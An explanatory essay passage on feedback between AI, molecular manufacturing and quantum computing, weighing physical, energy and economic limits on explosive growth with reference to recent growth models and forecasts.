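In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported success against 14 of 15 targets, with 22 to 35 percent of designs binding. Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran specialised programs that protein designers already used. This is still useful because someone without a protein designer's training can now start such a project in plain language.

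The costs show how quickly laboratory work becomes the bottleneck. Horsman puts the computing for the main run at 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost $50,000 at about $4 an hour, and guesses that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. A month later, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) described how AI had taken under four weeks to make more than 30 such programs run about four times as fast. The same speedup would cut the computing cost to $12,500 but the total by only a quarter, from about $150,000 to $112,500.

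A protein that only has to bind to one target is also much simpler than a machine part, which has to hold its shape under load, move as planned and fit the parts around it. AI therefore helps greatly with soft molecular parts, but its value for building hard materials atom by atom is still unproven.

### AI and quantum computing

An error-corrected quantum computer needs a decoder, a program on an ordinary computer that works out from the consistency checks which errors probably occurred. The decoder has to be fast as well as accurate, because at some gates the quantum computer must wait for it to catch up while new checks keep arriving. If the decoder needs *f* microseconds to process one microsecond of checks, each wait is about *f* times as long as the one before. The backlog clears if *f* is below 1, but if *f* is 1.1, the wait grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 such gates.

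Neural networks are good at this kind of pattern recognition, but most have been too slow. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) criticises earlier designs for pursuing accuracy and overlooking speed. Google's AlphaQubit 2 is both accurate and fast. In *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) ran it in under a microsecond per round on the surface code, the usual code for superconducting machines, up to distance 11. It was more accurate than the leading real-time decoders, and it also handled the colour code up to distance 9. Colour codes can use physical qubits more efficiently, but no earlier decoder had been fast enough for them on a superconducting machine.

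Tests on hardware are smaller. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a neural network on a reprogrammable chip connected to a superconducting processor. The loop from measurement to correction took 550 nanoseconds, well within the 1,250 nanoseconds of each round, but the test used only distance 3. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes another neural decoder that beat human-designed ones at distances up to 7 on China's Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor.

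Better decoding modestly reduces the number of qubits needed. If it raised the error threshold by 10 percent, a machine like Helios, where each step up in code size cuts errors twelvefold, would need about 7 percent fewer physical qubits for the same reliability. A machine where each step only halves the errors would need about 23 percent fewer.

AI can also shorten quantum calculations. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor-Quantum, which treats removing resource-intensive T gates from a circuit as a game. For one kind of multiplication, it found a method similar to the shortcut Anatoly Karatsuba discovered in 1960. Some of AI's discoveries concern what quantum computers cannot do. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated, computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that on most inputs an ordinary computer can roughly match any quantum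 algorithm's results without reading vastly more of the input. Exponential savings in the amount of input read therefore require inputs with special structure, as in Shor's algorithm.

Device tuning takes up a great deal of laboratory time. A silicon qubit may need eight or more voltages set correctly, and the right values differ from one device to the next. In 2020 Natalia Ares and colleagues at Oxford reported a program that tuned such devices in a median time of under 70 minutes, faster than their best human result and about 180 times faster than random search.

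AI could have a large effect on quantum computing because much of the remaining work is design. For example, most of the recent fall in the number of qubits that simulating FeMoco would require came from a new qubit design. AI systems working as researchers could produce more ideas of this kind, but someone would still have to make the chips, cool them and find out what went wrong.

### Molecular manufacturing and the limits of computing

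A bit that might be 0 or 1 has more entropy, or disorder, than a bit that is certainly 0. Erasing it removes that entropy, which has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

An H100 chip uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10¹⁵ multiplications or additions a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 240 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. That ratio overstates the waste because a single multiplication erases many intermediate bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

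Ordinary engineering can close some of that gap. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional silicon chips could become almost 200 times as efficient before reaching their own limits. One limit comes from heat, which can flip a weak signal. The chance of a flip is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a signal of energy E, so keeping it below one in 10¹⁵ takes about 35 kT. A switch that discards the signal's energy each time it switches therefore uses at least 50 times Landauer's minimum.

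Molecular manufacturing might make computers far more energy-efficient. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler designed a mechanical computer in which tiny rods slide and block one another, doing the job of transistors. He calculated that it would carry out a billion instructions a second on about 60 nanowatts, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per instruction. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the energy an H100 uses for a multiplication, though the two operations are not quite the same amount of work. In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and colleagues proposed a simpler design made only of links and rotating joints, and simulations suggested that it would also be very efficient.

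Computers can even go below the Landauer limit, because it applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can keep its intermediate results, copy the answer, and then run backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. This "reversible" computing needs extra memory and has to run slowly, since drag wastes less energy at low speed. Ten machines running at a tenth of the speed do as much work as one at full speed, for about a tenth of the energy. Molecular manufacturing would therefore complement reversible computing, because nanofactories could make the extra machines cheaply.

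How much this would help AI is less clear. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has historically improved about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain would take 23 years, so getting it from a single new technology would be extraordinary. But at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, the same gain would take only four years. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, the gain would equal four of the steps AI companies have been taking every year.

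All of these efficiency figures are theoretical. Nobody has built one of Drexler's molecular logic gates, and the friction that Jones worried about would reduce their efficiency.

### Could molecular manufacturing make a trillion qubits?

Placing atoms precisely already helps make some quantum computers. In one method, the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope removes hydrogen from chosen spots on silicon, phosphorus from a gas sticks there, and more silicon is grown over it. The spins of the phosphorus atoms and their electrons serve as qubits. Their positions matter because moving one atom by a nanometre can change how strongly it interacts with the next by a factor of two or three. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit processor of this kind. Narasimha and colleagues hope that automated placement of magnetic atoms on a superconductor could eventually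 produce another kind of qubit, with better built-in protection from errors.

Some futurists expect molecular manufacturing to produce machines with trillions of qubits. Space would not be a problem, since a trillion qubits, each a phosphorus atom, would fit in a square centimetre if spaced 10 nanometres apart.

The difficulty is controlling the qubits. If half of them carried out a check every microsecond, the chip would produce 5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. Moving a bit off a chip takes about a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) with good current technology, so moving the check results alone would release about 500 kilowatts of heat. Silicon qubits have to stay at around 1 kelvin or below, and at those temperatures a typical laboratory refrigerator removes a watt or less.

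Physics does not rule out a better control system. At 1 kelvin, the Landauer limit, which is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is about 10⁻²³ joules, so erasing all those check results could in principle release only 5 microwatts of heat. But the machine would need cold, extremely efficient computers right next to the qubits, and nobody has designed them. Even with perfectly placed atoms, the qubits would still suffer errors from stray electric charges, imperfect control pulses and faulty measurements.

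It is also unclear what the extra qubits would be used for. At a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, a trillion physical qubits would give a billion logical ones, while the best-known uses need only thousands. Most of the machine would in effect be many smaller quantum computers working in parallel. That would be valuable for running many separate calculations, but it would not bring exponential speedups to problems that lack the right structure.

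### Quantum computing and the design of molecular tools

A quantum computer could help molecular manufacturing by predicting which bonds a tool will form and break. How much this helps depends on how accurate the predictions must be. Suppose a tool can cause either the right reaction or a wrong one, and thermal fluctuations determine which happens. For the wrong one to happen only once in 10¹⁵ attempts at room temperature, it must require about 35 kT more energy than the right one, by the same formula as for the switch. That is 0.9 electronvolts, or about 21 kilocalories per mole, close to the margin Drexler used in *Nanosystems*.

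Ordinary quantum chemistry on classical computers is often wrong by a few kilocalories per mole for reactions like these, which matters little when the margin is 21. Engineers would mostly want reactions with wide margins, and classical methods can usually find those. CBN's carbon tool, with its two almost equally strong bonds, was an exception. But when the tool's grip on silicon proved unreliable, the company made a better tool, which is usually more practical than calculating a narrow margin more precisely.

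Proposed nanofactories also rely mostly on carbon, hydrogen, silicon and germanium. Breaking one or two bonds between these atoms disturbs only a few electrons in a complicated way, so it is much easier to simulate than FeMoco, which has seven iron atoms. Size is the harder problem, because a tool, its handle and the workpiece can together have thousands of moving atoms.

AI is probably the better tool for that problem. In 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million quantum-chemistry calculations run on ordinary computers. Neural networks trained on such collections can predict the forces on atoms thousands of times faster than the original calculations, with similar accuracy for molecules like those in the collection. AI and quantum computing are therefore partly substitutes here. Quantum computers could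 still check the hardest cases, supply better training data, or help design metal catalysts that make raw materials for a nanofactory. This would be useful, but it is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds a nanofactory.

### Whether the loop closes

A feedback loop through all three technologies would require quantum computing to give the other two a good part of the help it gets from them, and on present evidence it does not. Its usefulness to AI is limited mainly because ordinary data is hard to load into a quantum computer, and it helps molecular manufacturing mostly by checking answers. Quantum computing may benefit greatly from AI without adding much to the feedback.

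The remaining pair, AI and molecular manufacturing, is essentially Gubrud's loop from 1997. In the loop between AI and ordinary chips, each new generation of chips helps AI within a year or two, but mechanosynthesis would give AI almost nothing until it could make computer parts in huge numbers. For most of its development, mechanosynthesis would therefore receive help from AI without helping in return, and AI or outside funding would have to sustain the work. Specialised molecular electronics might give AI some help earlier, but a few laboratory devices would not noticeably speed up AI research.

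If a nanofactory could make more nanofactories as well as computers thousands of times as efficient as today's, molecular manufacturing might suddenly speed up AI a great deal. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can advance molecular manufacturing that far without getting that help in return.

### Can enough AI labour overcome the physical obstacles?

Many people who expect rapid change start with AI research itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research has many measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. AI systems that excel at this research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be better at nearly everything. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains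 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI will accelerate AI research. In a November 2026 discussion (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said the full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He thought there was a better than even chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent and his median date for full automation at 2040. They disagreed mainly over whether better software could sustain the acceleration with a fixed supply of chips. Even if Kokotajlo is right, the physical work on a nanofactory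 would still have to be done.

Protein design provides the best evidence that AI can reduce that work. RFdiffusion's success rate was about a hundred times that of its developers' earlier method, so each success took far fewer laboratory tests. Very capable AI might do the same for molecular tools by choosing better experiments, running many microscopes day and night, and designing faster instruments. A thousand low-temperature STMs might cost around a billion dollars, which a large company could afford.

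But AI has far less data to learn from when it works with single molecules on a surface. Each move and scan took so long that Narasimha and colleagues collected little data, so they added artificial variations to enlarge the dataset. Success was easy to check because a scan shows whether the molecule has arrived, but a system that makes 900 attempts in 25 hours learns far more slowly than one that can run a million software tests.

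Suppose molecular manufacturing needs 40 generations of tools, each built with the one before, and each generation takes two months of design and one month of experiments. The programme would take ten years. If AI made design instantaneous, the experiments would still take 40 months. Extra microscopes would allow more tools to be tested in each generation, but the next generation still could not start until the current one worked. For the programme to finish in a year, AI would also have to cut each generation's experiments to about nine days.

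Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason for caution, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America describes a similar result from METR, whose staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Deciding which of many possible routes to a nanofactory deserves ten years of work is also an open-ended task, and harder to verify than the placement of an atom.

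Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and that the usual training methods work on them but take longer. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will never have scientific judgment, but a weaker one to the problem of physical delay, because even a system with excellent judgment has to wait for the results of its experiments.

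AI may also keep doing better in simulations than in the real world. In a podcast that 张 summarised in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that if no superintelligence explosion had happened by 2036, this would be the most likely reason. Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Laboratory work is harder than folding laundry, but much of it consists of handling samples and equipment, so better robots would help.

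Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who find a bottleneck should then ask how to widen it. For molecular manufacturing, this means faster scanning, tips that repair themselves and tools that reload without an operator. AI could help with all three, so today's pace is a poor guide to what is possible. But the claim that AI labour will easily overcome the physical obstacles goes well beyond the evidence. A convincing early sign that it could would be an AI-run laboratory that shortened the development of each generation of tools severalfold, not just one that proposed more designs.

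The ratings below are for how much each technology would speed up or improve another. "Unproven" means the effect could be large but depends on something nobody has yet demonstrated.

| Link | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI to protein-based nanotechnology | Strong | AI designs often bind their targets, though machines are much harder to design |
| AI to molecular manufacturing in hard materials | Unproven | AI can move molecules, but slowly and with little data to learn from |
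| AI to quantum computing | Strong | AI already improves decoding, circuits and tuning, but cannot replace building and testing hardware |
| Molecular manufacturing to AI | Unproven | Calculations suggest far more efficient computers, but nobody has built the parts |
| Molecular manufacturing to quantum computing | Unproven | Precise placement helps small devices, but control and cooling limit large ones |
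| Quantum computing to molecular manufacturing | Weak | Classical methods and AI seem good enough for most of the reactions |
| Quantum computing to AI | Weak | Loading ordinary data removes most of the known speedups |

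## The argument for explosive economic growth

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more, about ten times as fast as in recent decades. The economy would then double in a little over two and a half years instead of about 23. The case for this has three steps. AGI lets people manufacture labour, machines that build machines let the capital stock expand itself, and molecular manufacturing shortens each doubling. Standard growth models support the first two steps if machines can do every necessary task, so most of the dispute is about how long some tasks will still need people. Molecular manufacturing could speed up growth further, but limited energy would keep an economy of nanofactories from doubling nearly as fast as a single nanofactory might.

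### Workers that factories can make

Labour is scarce because firms cannot buy more workers the way they buy more machines. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), this scarcity is why wages rose so much after the Industrial Revolution, lifting living standards in rich countries about twentyfold. AI and robots that could do all human work would end the scarcity, because people could order more of them as needed.

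In a fully automated economy, yearly output is AK. K is the value of all the machines, including robots and computers, and A is what a dollar's worth of them produces in a year. If owners put a share s of output into new machines, and a share δ of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = sA − δ.

Growth at this rate does not slow down as machines accumulate, whereas growth in an ordinary economy does, because an extra machine is worth little when there is nobody to run it.

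Full automation is not enough for explosive growth, however. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that Americans invest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. With those values, the growth rate g is only 3 percent a year. The capital stock would double every year if owners invested half of output and each dollar of capital produced about $1.50 a year. A robot that cost $50,000 and did work worth $75,000 a year would be that productive, but the mines, power plants and factories needed to build and run it would have to be equally productive per dollar.

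In their review of the theory, revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, since machines could then copy themselves. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it without automated production. The case for explosive growth therefore depends heavily on robots and factories, even if AI makes major scientific discoveries.

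### How fast the stock might double

Drexler's *Radical Abundance* (2013) describes desktop or garage-sized factories that would need less fuel, land and energy than today's supply chains. Drexler expects them to do for physical goods something similar to what computers did for information, which became almost free to copy. The book is more about low costs than growth rates, but the nanofactory described in *Nanosystems* could copy itself in about an hour. If a one-kilogram factory and its descendants kept copying at that rate for 50 hours, they would weigh about as much as everything people have ever built, roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes. The economy would therefore not double every hour, even if a well-supplied factory could copy itself that fast.

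Kurzweil instead extrapolated from past progress, forecasting in *The Singularity Is Near* that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Genewein and colleagues connect this book and its 2024 successor with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, until output becomes infinite on a finite date. They add that in any finite system, friction slows growth long before then, producing an S-curve. Kurzweil's best evidence also came from computing, and is little guide to how quickly a steelworks could copy itself.

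IEET's *Next Big Thing*, a 2005 essay, reports economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the industrial economy doubled about every fifteen years, sixty times faster than under farming. Another sixtyfold jump would give a doubling time of three months. But there have been only two earlier jumps, to farming and to industry, which is very little to extrapolate from.

The most detailed scenario comes from Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, written for Forethought. They expect three stages:

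| Stage | What changes | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI tells people what to do and how to do it better | Physical output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots replace human workers and build more robots | The stock doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build more of themselves | The stock doubles in days or weeks |

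Estimates of the pace of the later stages are based partly on experience curves, which describe how costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time total past production doubles. Solar panel costs have fallen by about 20 percent per doubling. If robots followed the same curve and the time needed to copy them fell with their cost, and the first doubling of their total number took one year, the next would take 0.8 years, the one after that 0.64 years, and so on. Ten doublings would then take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the eleventh would take 39 days. If the pattern never stopped, the number of robots would become infinite after five years, so the doubling time must stop shrinking at some point.

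Hadshar and Davidson use living things as a guide to where the acceleration of economic growth might stop. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that evolution did not have to find the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah's speed does not limit how fast robots can run. That is fair, but organisms that copy themselves quickly are much simpler than an economy. Some algae double in a couple of hours without having to make steel, chips or power lines. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for the economy doubling every week and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

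A 2026 essay, *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, tests such numbers against data on what American industries buy from one another. If a solar panel needs ten days to produce the energy that went into making it, a solar-powered economy cannot multiply much faster than that, however cheap everything else is. The essay finds that the economy could double in about seven months at best if robots replaced workers and factories ran at full capacity using present methods. If today's solar panels supplied the power, doubling would take about 17 months.

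As a remedy, the essay proposes flimsier solar panels. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, which is pointless if the number of panels doubles every few weeks. Thin panels designed to last one year, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate the energy used to make them in about ten days. Allowing for the factories that make them and for production delays, the power supply could double in 16 days. That limit applies only to energy, and the essay concedes that robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, may take longer to multiply.

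If this is right, the power supply could grow explosively without molecular manufacturing. Nanofactories would contribute most where ordinary industry is slowest, by making complicated things such as robots and chips in a few steps, but they would still need energy. Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of diamond takes at least 33 megajoules. A square metre of solar panel, averaging 40 watts over day and night, collects that much in nine and a half days. If the panels and machines together weighed a kilogram per square metre of panel, they would take about a week to double, no matter how fast the molecular arms moved. At 100 grams per square metre, they might double in less than a day. Drexler's one-hour estimate avoids this limit because the factory starts with energy-rich organic molecules, which would have to be supplied.

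Efficiency matters just as much. Freitas and Merkle's sound-powered assembler is so inefficient that assemblers using all the power people use today would produce only about 170,000 tonnes of goods a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the world's steel output.

### Energy, heat, land and raw materials

A stock of machines that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Thirteen doublings would raise energy use to about 164,000 terawatts, nearly all of that sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as the stock of machines, this would take 13 years with the stock doubling every year, or six months with it doubling every two weeks. At 2.3 percent a year, which is closer to past growth in energy use, it would take about 400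 years. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates on his blog, Do the Math, that growth at 2.3 percent would require the sun's entire output within 1,400 years.

Output can grow faster than energy use, but producing ten times as much value per joule allows only 3.3 more doublings of output, or about three years and four months of growth at one doubling a year.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit", the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so an extra H terawatts would change the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin to roughly

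T = 288 × (1 + H/122,000)^(1/4),

where 122,000 terawatts is the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. Boiling would come after about 13.4 doublings of today's energy use, but life would become very difficult much earlier. Eight doublings would warm the surface by about 3 °C and ten doublings by about 11 °C, even before extra water vapour in the air made matters worse. An economy that used a thousand times as much energy, and got it from fusion, would therefore be disastrous for its inhabitants.

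Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but it does not remove the limit. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, found that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years (about 14 doublings) if its energy use grew by 1 percent a year, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself.

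Land would run out sooner than sunlight. The essay on cheap power estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's level. The practical limit would be lower, since people would presumably want to keep some land for farms, forests and houses.

Raw materials are a more flexible limit. On the same essay's figures, building 100 terawatts of its thin panels would take more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, while copper would become a serious problem only when panels covered most of the land. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that very advanced technology could recover scattered minerals or make substitutes for them, but that this would take energy, so energy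 would become the limit behind all the others. Molecular manufacturing fits this reasoning well because, as Clarke and Whittlestone note, it would use abundant elements. Even carbon is finite, however, and known fossil reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of it, slightly less than the weight of everything people have built.

These limits rule out endless growth on Earth, but they leave room for an economy that uses hundreds of times as much energy as today's. Eight doublings in eight years would still be by far the fastest growth in history. Physical limits therefore constrain how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start.

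### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose that each unit of output takes 100 hours of work. Machines take over 80 of those hours for free, but only people can do the other 20. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, they can make five units in the time that one used to take. Output can therefore rise at most fivefold, however many machines there are, unless people get faster at those tasks. Spread over 20 years, a fivefold rise would mean growth of 8.4 percent a year, after which growth would slow again.

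The limit of five assumes that using more of the cheap, automated goods cannot make up for scarce human work at all. Economists describe how well it can with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, nothing makes up for a missing task, and when σ is 1 or more, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by

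(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

as long as the work done on all other tasks stays the same. They set σ at 0.3, while Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5. In the example above, c is 0.8, and the workers whose jobs disappear could multiply output by a further five if they all moved to the remaining tasks:

| σ | Output if displaced workers do nothing | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
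|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.75 | 125 times | 625 times |

Nobody knows σ for an economy with AGI, and a modest change in it greatly changes the predicted growth. With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti find that infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share now paid for cognitive work, would raise output by only about 18 percent. The same formula suggests that molecular manufacturing without AGI would raise it even less. Manufacturing makes up about 16 percent of world output. If all of it became free, output would rise by about 8 percent with σ at 0.3 and 19 percent with σ at 0.5. The gain is limited because people would still have to staff the hospitals, schools and building sites.

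Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as a similar obstacle, because the cost of verification limits growth if AI produces work more cheaply than people can verify it.

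The obvious reply is that machines will take over the remaining tasks as well. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that robots now have software that can learn, so what remains is mostly ordinary hardware engineering and more training. AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks supports the claim about learning, but it is weaker evidence that engineers can build robot hands durable enough to work all day in a half-renovated house.

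A better argument in the same post is that some human tasks do not hold back anything else. Even if people insist on human nurses and footballers, robot factories can still build more robot factories. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, from "accessory" work, which is not. Wiring a new power station is bottleneck work, but professional sport is probably accessory. The distinction also means the two sides sometimes measure different things. The number of machines could double every year while measured GDP grows much more slowly, because people spend most of their money on the few things only other people can provide.

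### What the growth models conclude

Growth models from 2025 and 2026 give answers that range from almost no change to a mathematical singularity:

| Model | Result | Assumption it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, based on all private business | Growth of 2.5 percent a year in 2075 | Machines keep improving at their past average rate |
| Jones and Tonetti, based on the computer industry | Growth near 10 percent in 2040 and infinite income before 2060 | Machines improve everywhere as fast as in computing, and eventually do every task |
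| Korinek and colleagues | Output in 2030 is 1.6, 8 or 32 percent higher than without AI | How much cognitive work AI takes over; robots do not advance quickly |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years in one simulation | Feedback between research and output outweighs diminishing returns |
| Restrepo | Output eventually grows in proportion to computing power | Computers can do all bottleneck work |

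Charles Jones co-wrote both the model in which growth barely speeds up by 2075 and the one in which it could reach 15 percent a year by 2030. Anton Korinek worked on that second model and on the one with a singularity. The forecasts therefore differ less in their economic theory than in their assumptions about what machines will be able to do and how soon.

Jones and Tonetti have the strongest historical evidence. They estimate that if American firms had automated nothing more after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth, because automation moved work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But their figure for how fast firms automated comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half that figure, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and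 people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In their slower forecast, it hardly matters for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people, because at past rates they would take so long to get there. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects modest growth in the medium term. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

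The lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity do not cover AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, so they are not much of a guide to AGI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices, estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year.

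In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, such AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by then, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. They say this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback that Davidson and colleagues include. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they don't project beyond 2030.

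Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. A possible weakness is that research may be hard to divide among so many workers. Some laboratory experiments, for example, have to be done one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the past a shortage of research effort usually limited progress more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. If AI multiplied the effort enormously, that difficulty could become the main limit, and it would be hard to predict from past growth rates.

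At the opposite extreme from Restrepo, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power if automating some essential physical task would take infinite computation. The logic is correct, but the assumption is very strong. People do every such task with a finite brain and body, so a finite machine should be able to do it too. The computation required is more plausibly large but finite, which would delay explosive growth instead of preventing it.

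The slower models seem more convincing for the next few years, because AI is advancing much faster in offices than on building sites. Growth in the longer run depends mostly on robots. If they become as versatile as human workers and cheap enough to repay their cost within a year, the historical averages behind Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast will no longer be a good guide.

### Adoption, regulation and demand

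Useful machines often spread slowly. The economic historian Paul David found that around 1900, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, but this had to wait until old buildings wore out and engineers learned new layouts.

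AGI might avoid some of this delay, because it could redesign the factory as well as work in it. Falling prices would also give firms a strong reason to adopt AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1 in ten years. Physical equipment will not get cheaper that fast, and much of it needs permission. American power projects completed in recent years typically took about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. If approval for each doubling of the power supply took five years, the supply could grow by no more than 15 percent a year, even if robots built everything overnight.

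Governments could shorten these waits, and competition gives them a reason to. If a country with 1 percent of world output let its economy double every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, after seven years it would produce more than all other countries combined. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the world like this, and suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in building industry quickly. The possible military uses of so much production would add to the pressure.

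A small country could not grow this fast on solar power alone. If its energy use grew in step with its output, it would need about 26 terawatts after seven years. At 40 watts per square metre, that would take about 640,000 square kilometres of panels, an area somewhat smaller than Texas. The country would need a large territory, nuclear power or the cooperation of other countries, any of which would give outsiders or its own citizens some chance to object. Competition makes it less likely that everyone will hold back for long, but it does not guarantee that anyone will move as fast as technology allows.

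Explosive growth also requires demand for the output. This is less of a problem during the fastest growth, because most of what the economy produces then is more machines, which the owners of machines buy. China has invested more than 40 percent of its output for most of this century, so investing half is conceivable. But owners will keep investing only if they expect someone to want the final products. People may not want a thousand times as much food or furniture, although they might want far more medical research, space travel or computing.

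Most growth models leave this question out. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that theirs omits the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, which would reduce demand for everything else. The result would depend partly on who receives the gains. Pueyo raises the possibility that firms keep growing by selling to one another, for instance through online services, while human welfare stays the same or falls. Greater efficiency would not necessarily protect the environment either, since companies might use the resources they save to expand. GDP could then grow explosively without producing the abundance that Drexler hopes for.

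### What quantum computing adds

Quantum computing has a very small part in this argument. Hadshar and Davidson's scenario goes from human workers to robots to nanotechnology without needing a quantum computer, and quantum computing has no separate role in the growth models above. It does not replace workers or make copies of machines. Its main contribution to growth would be as a research tool, especially in chemistry.

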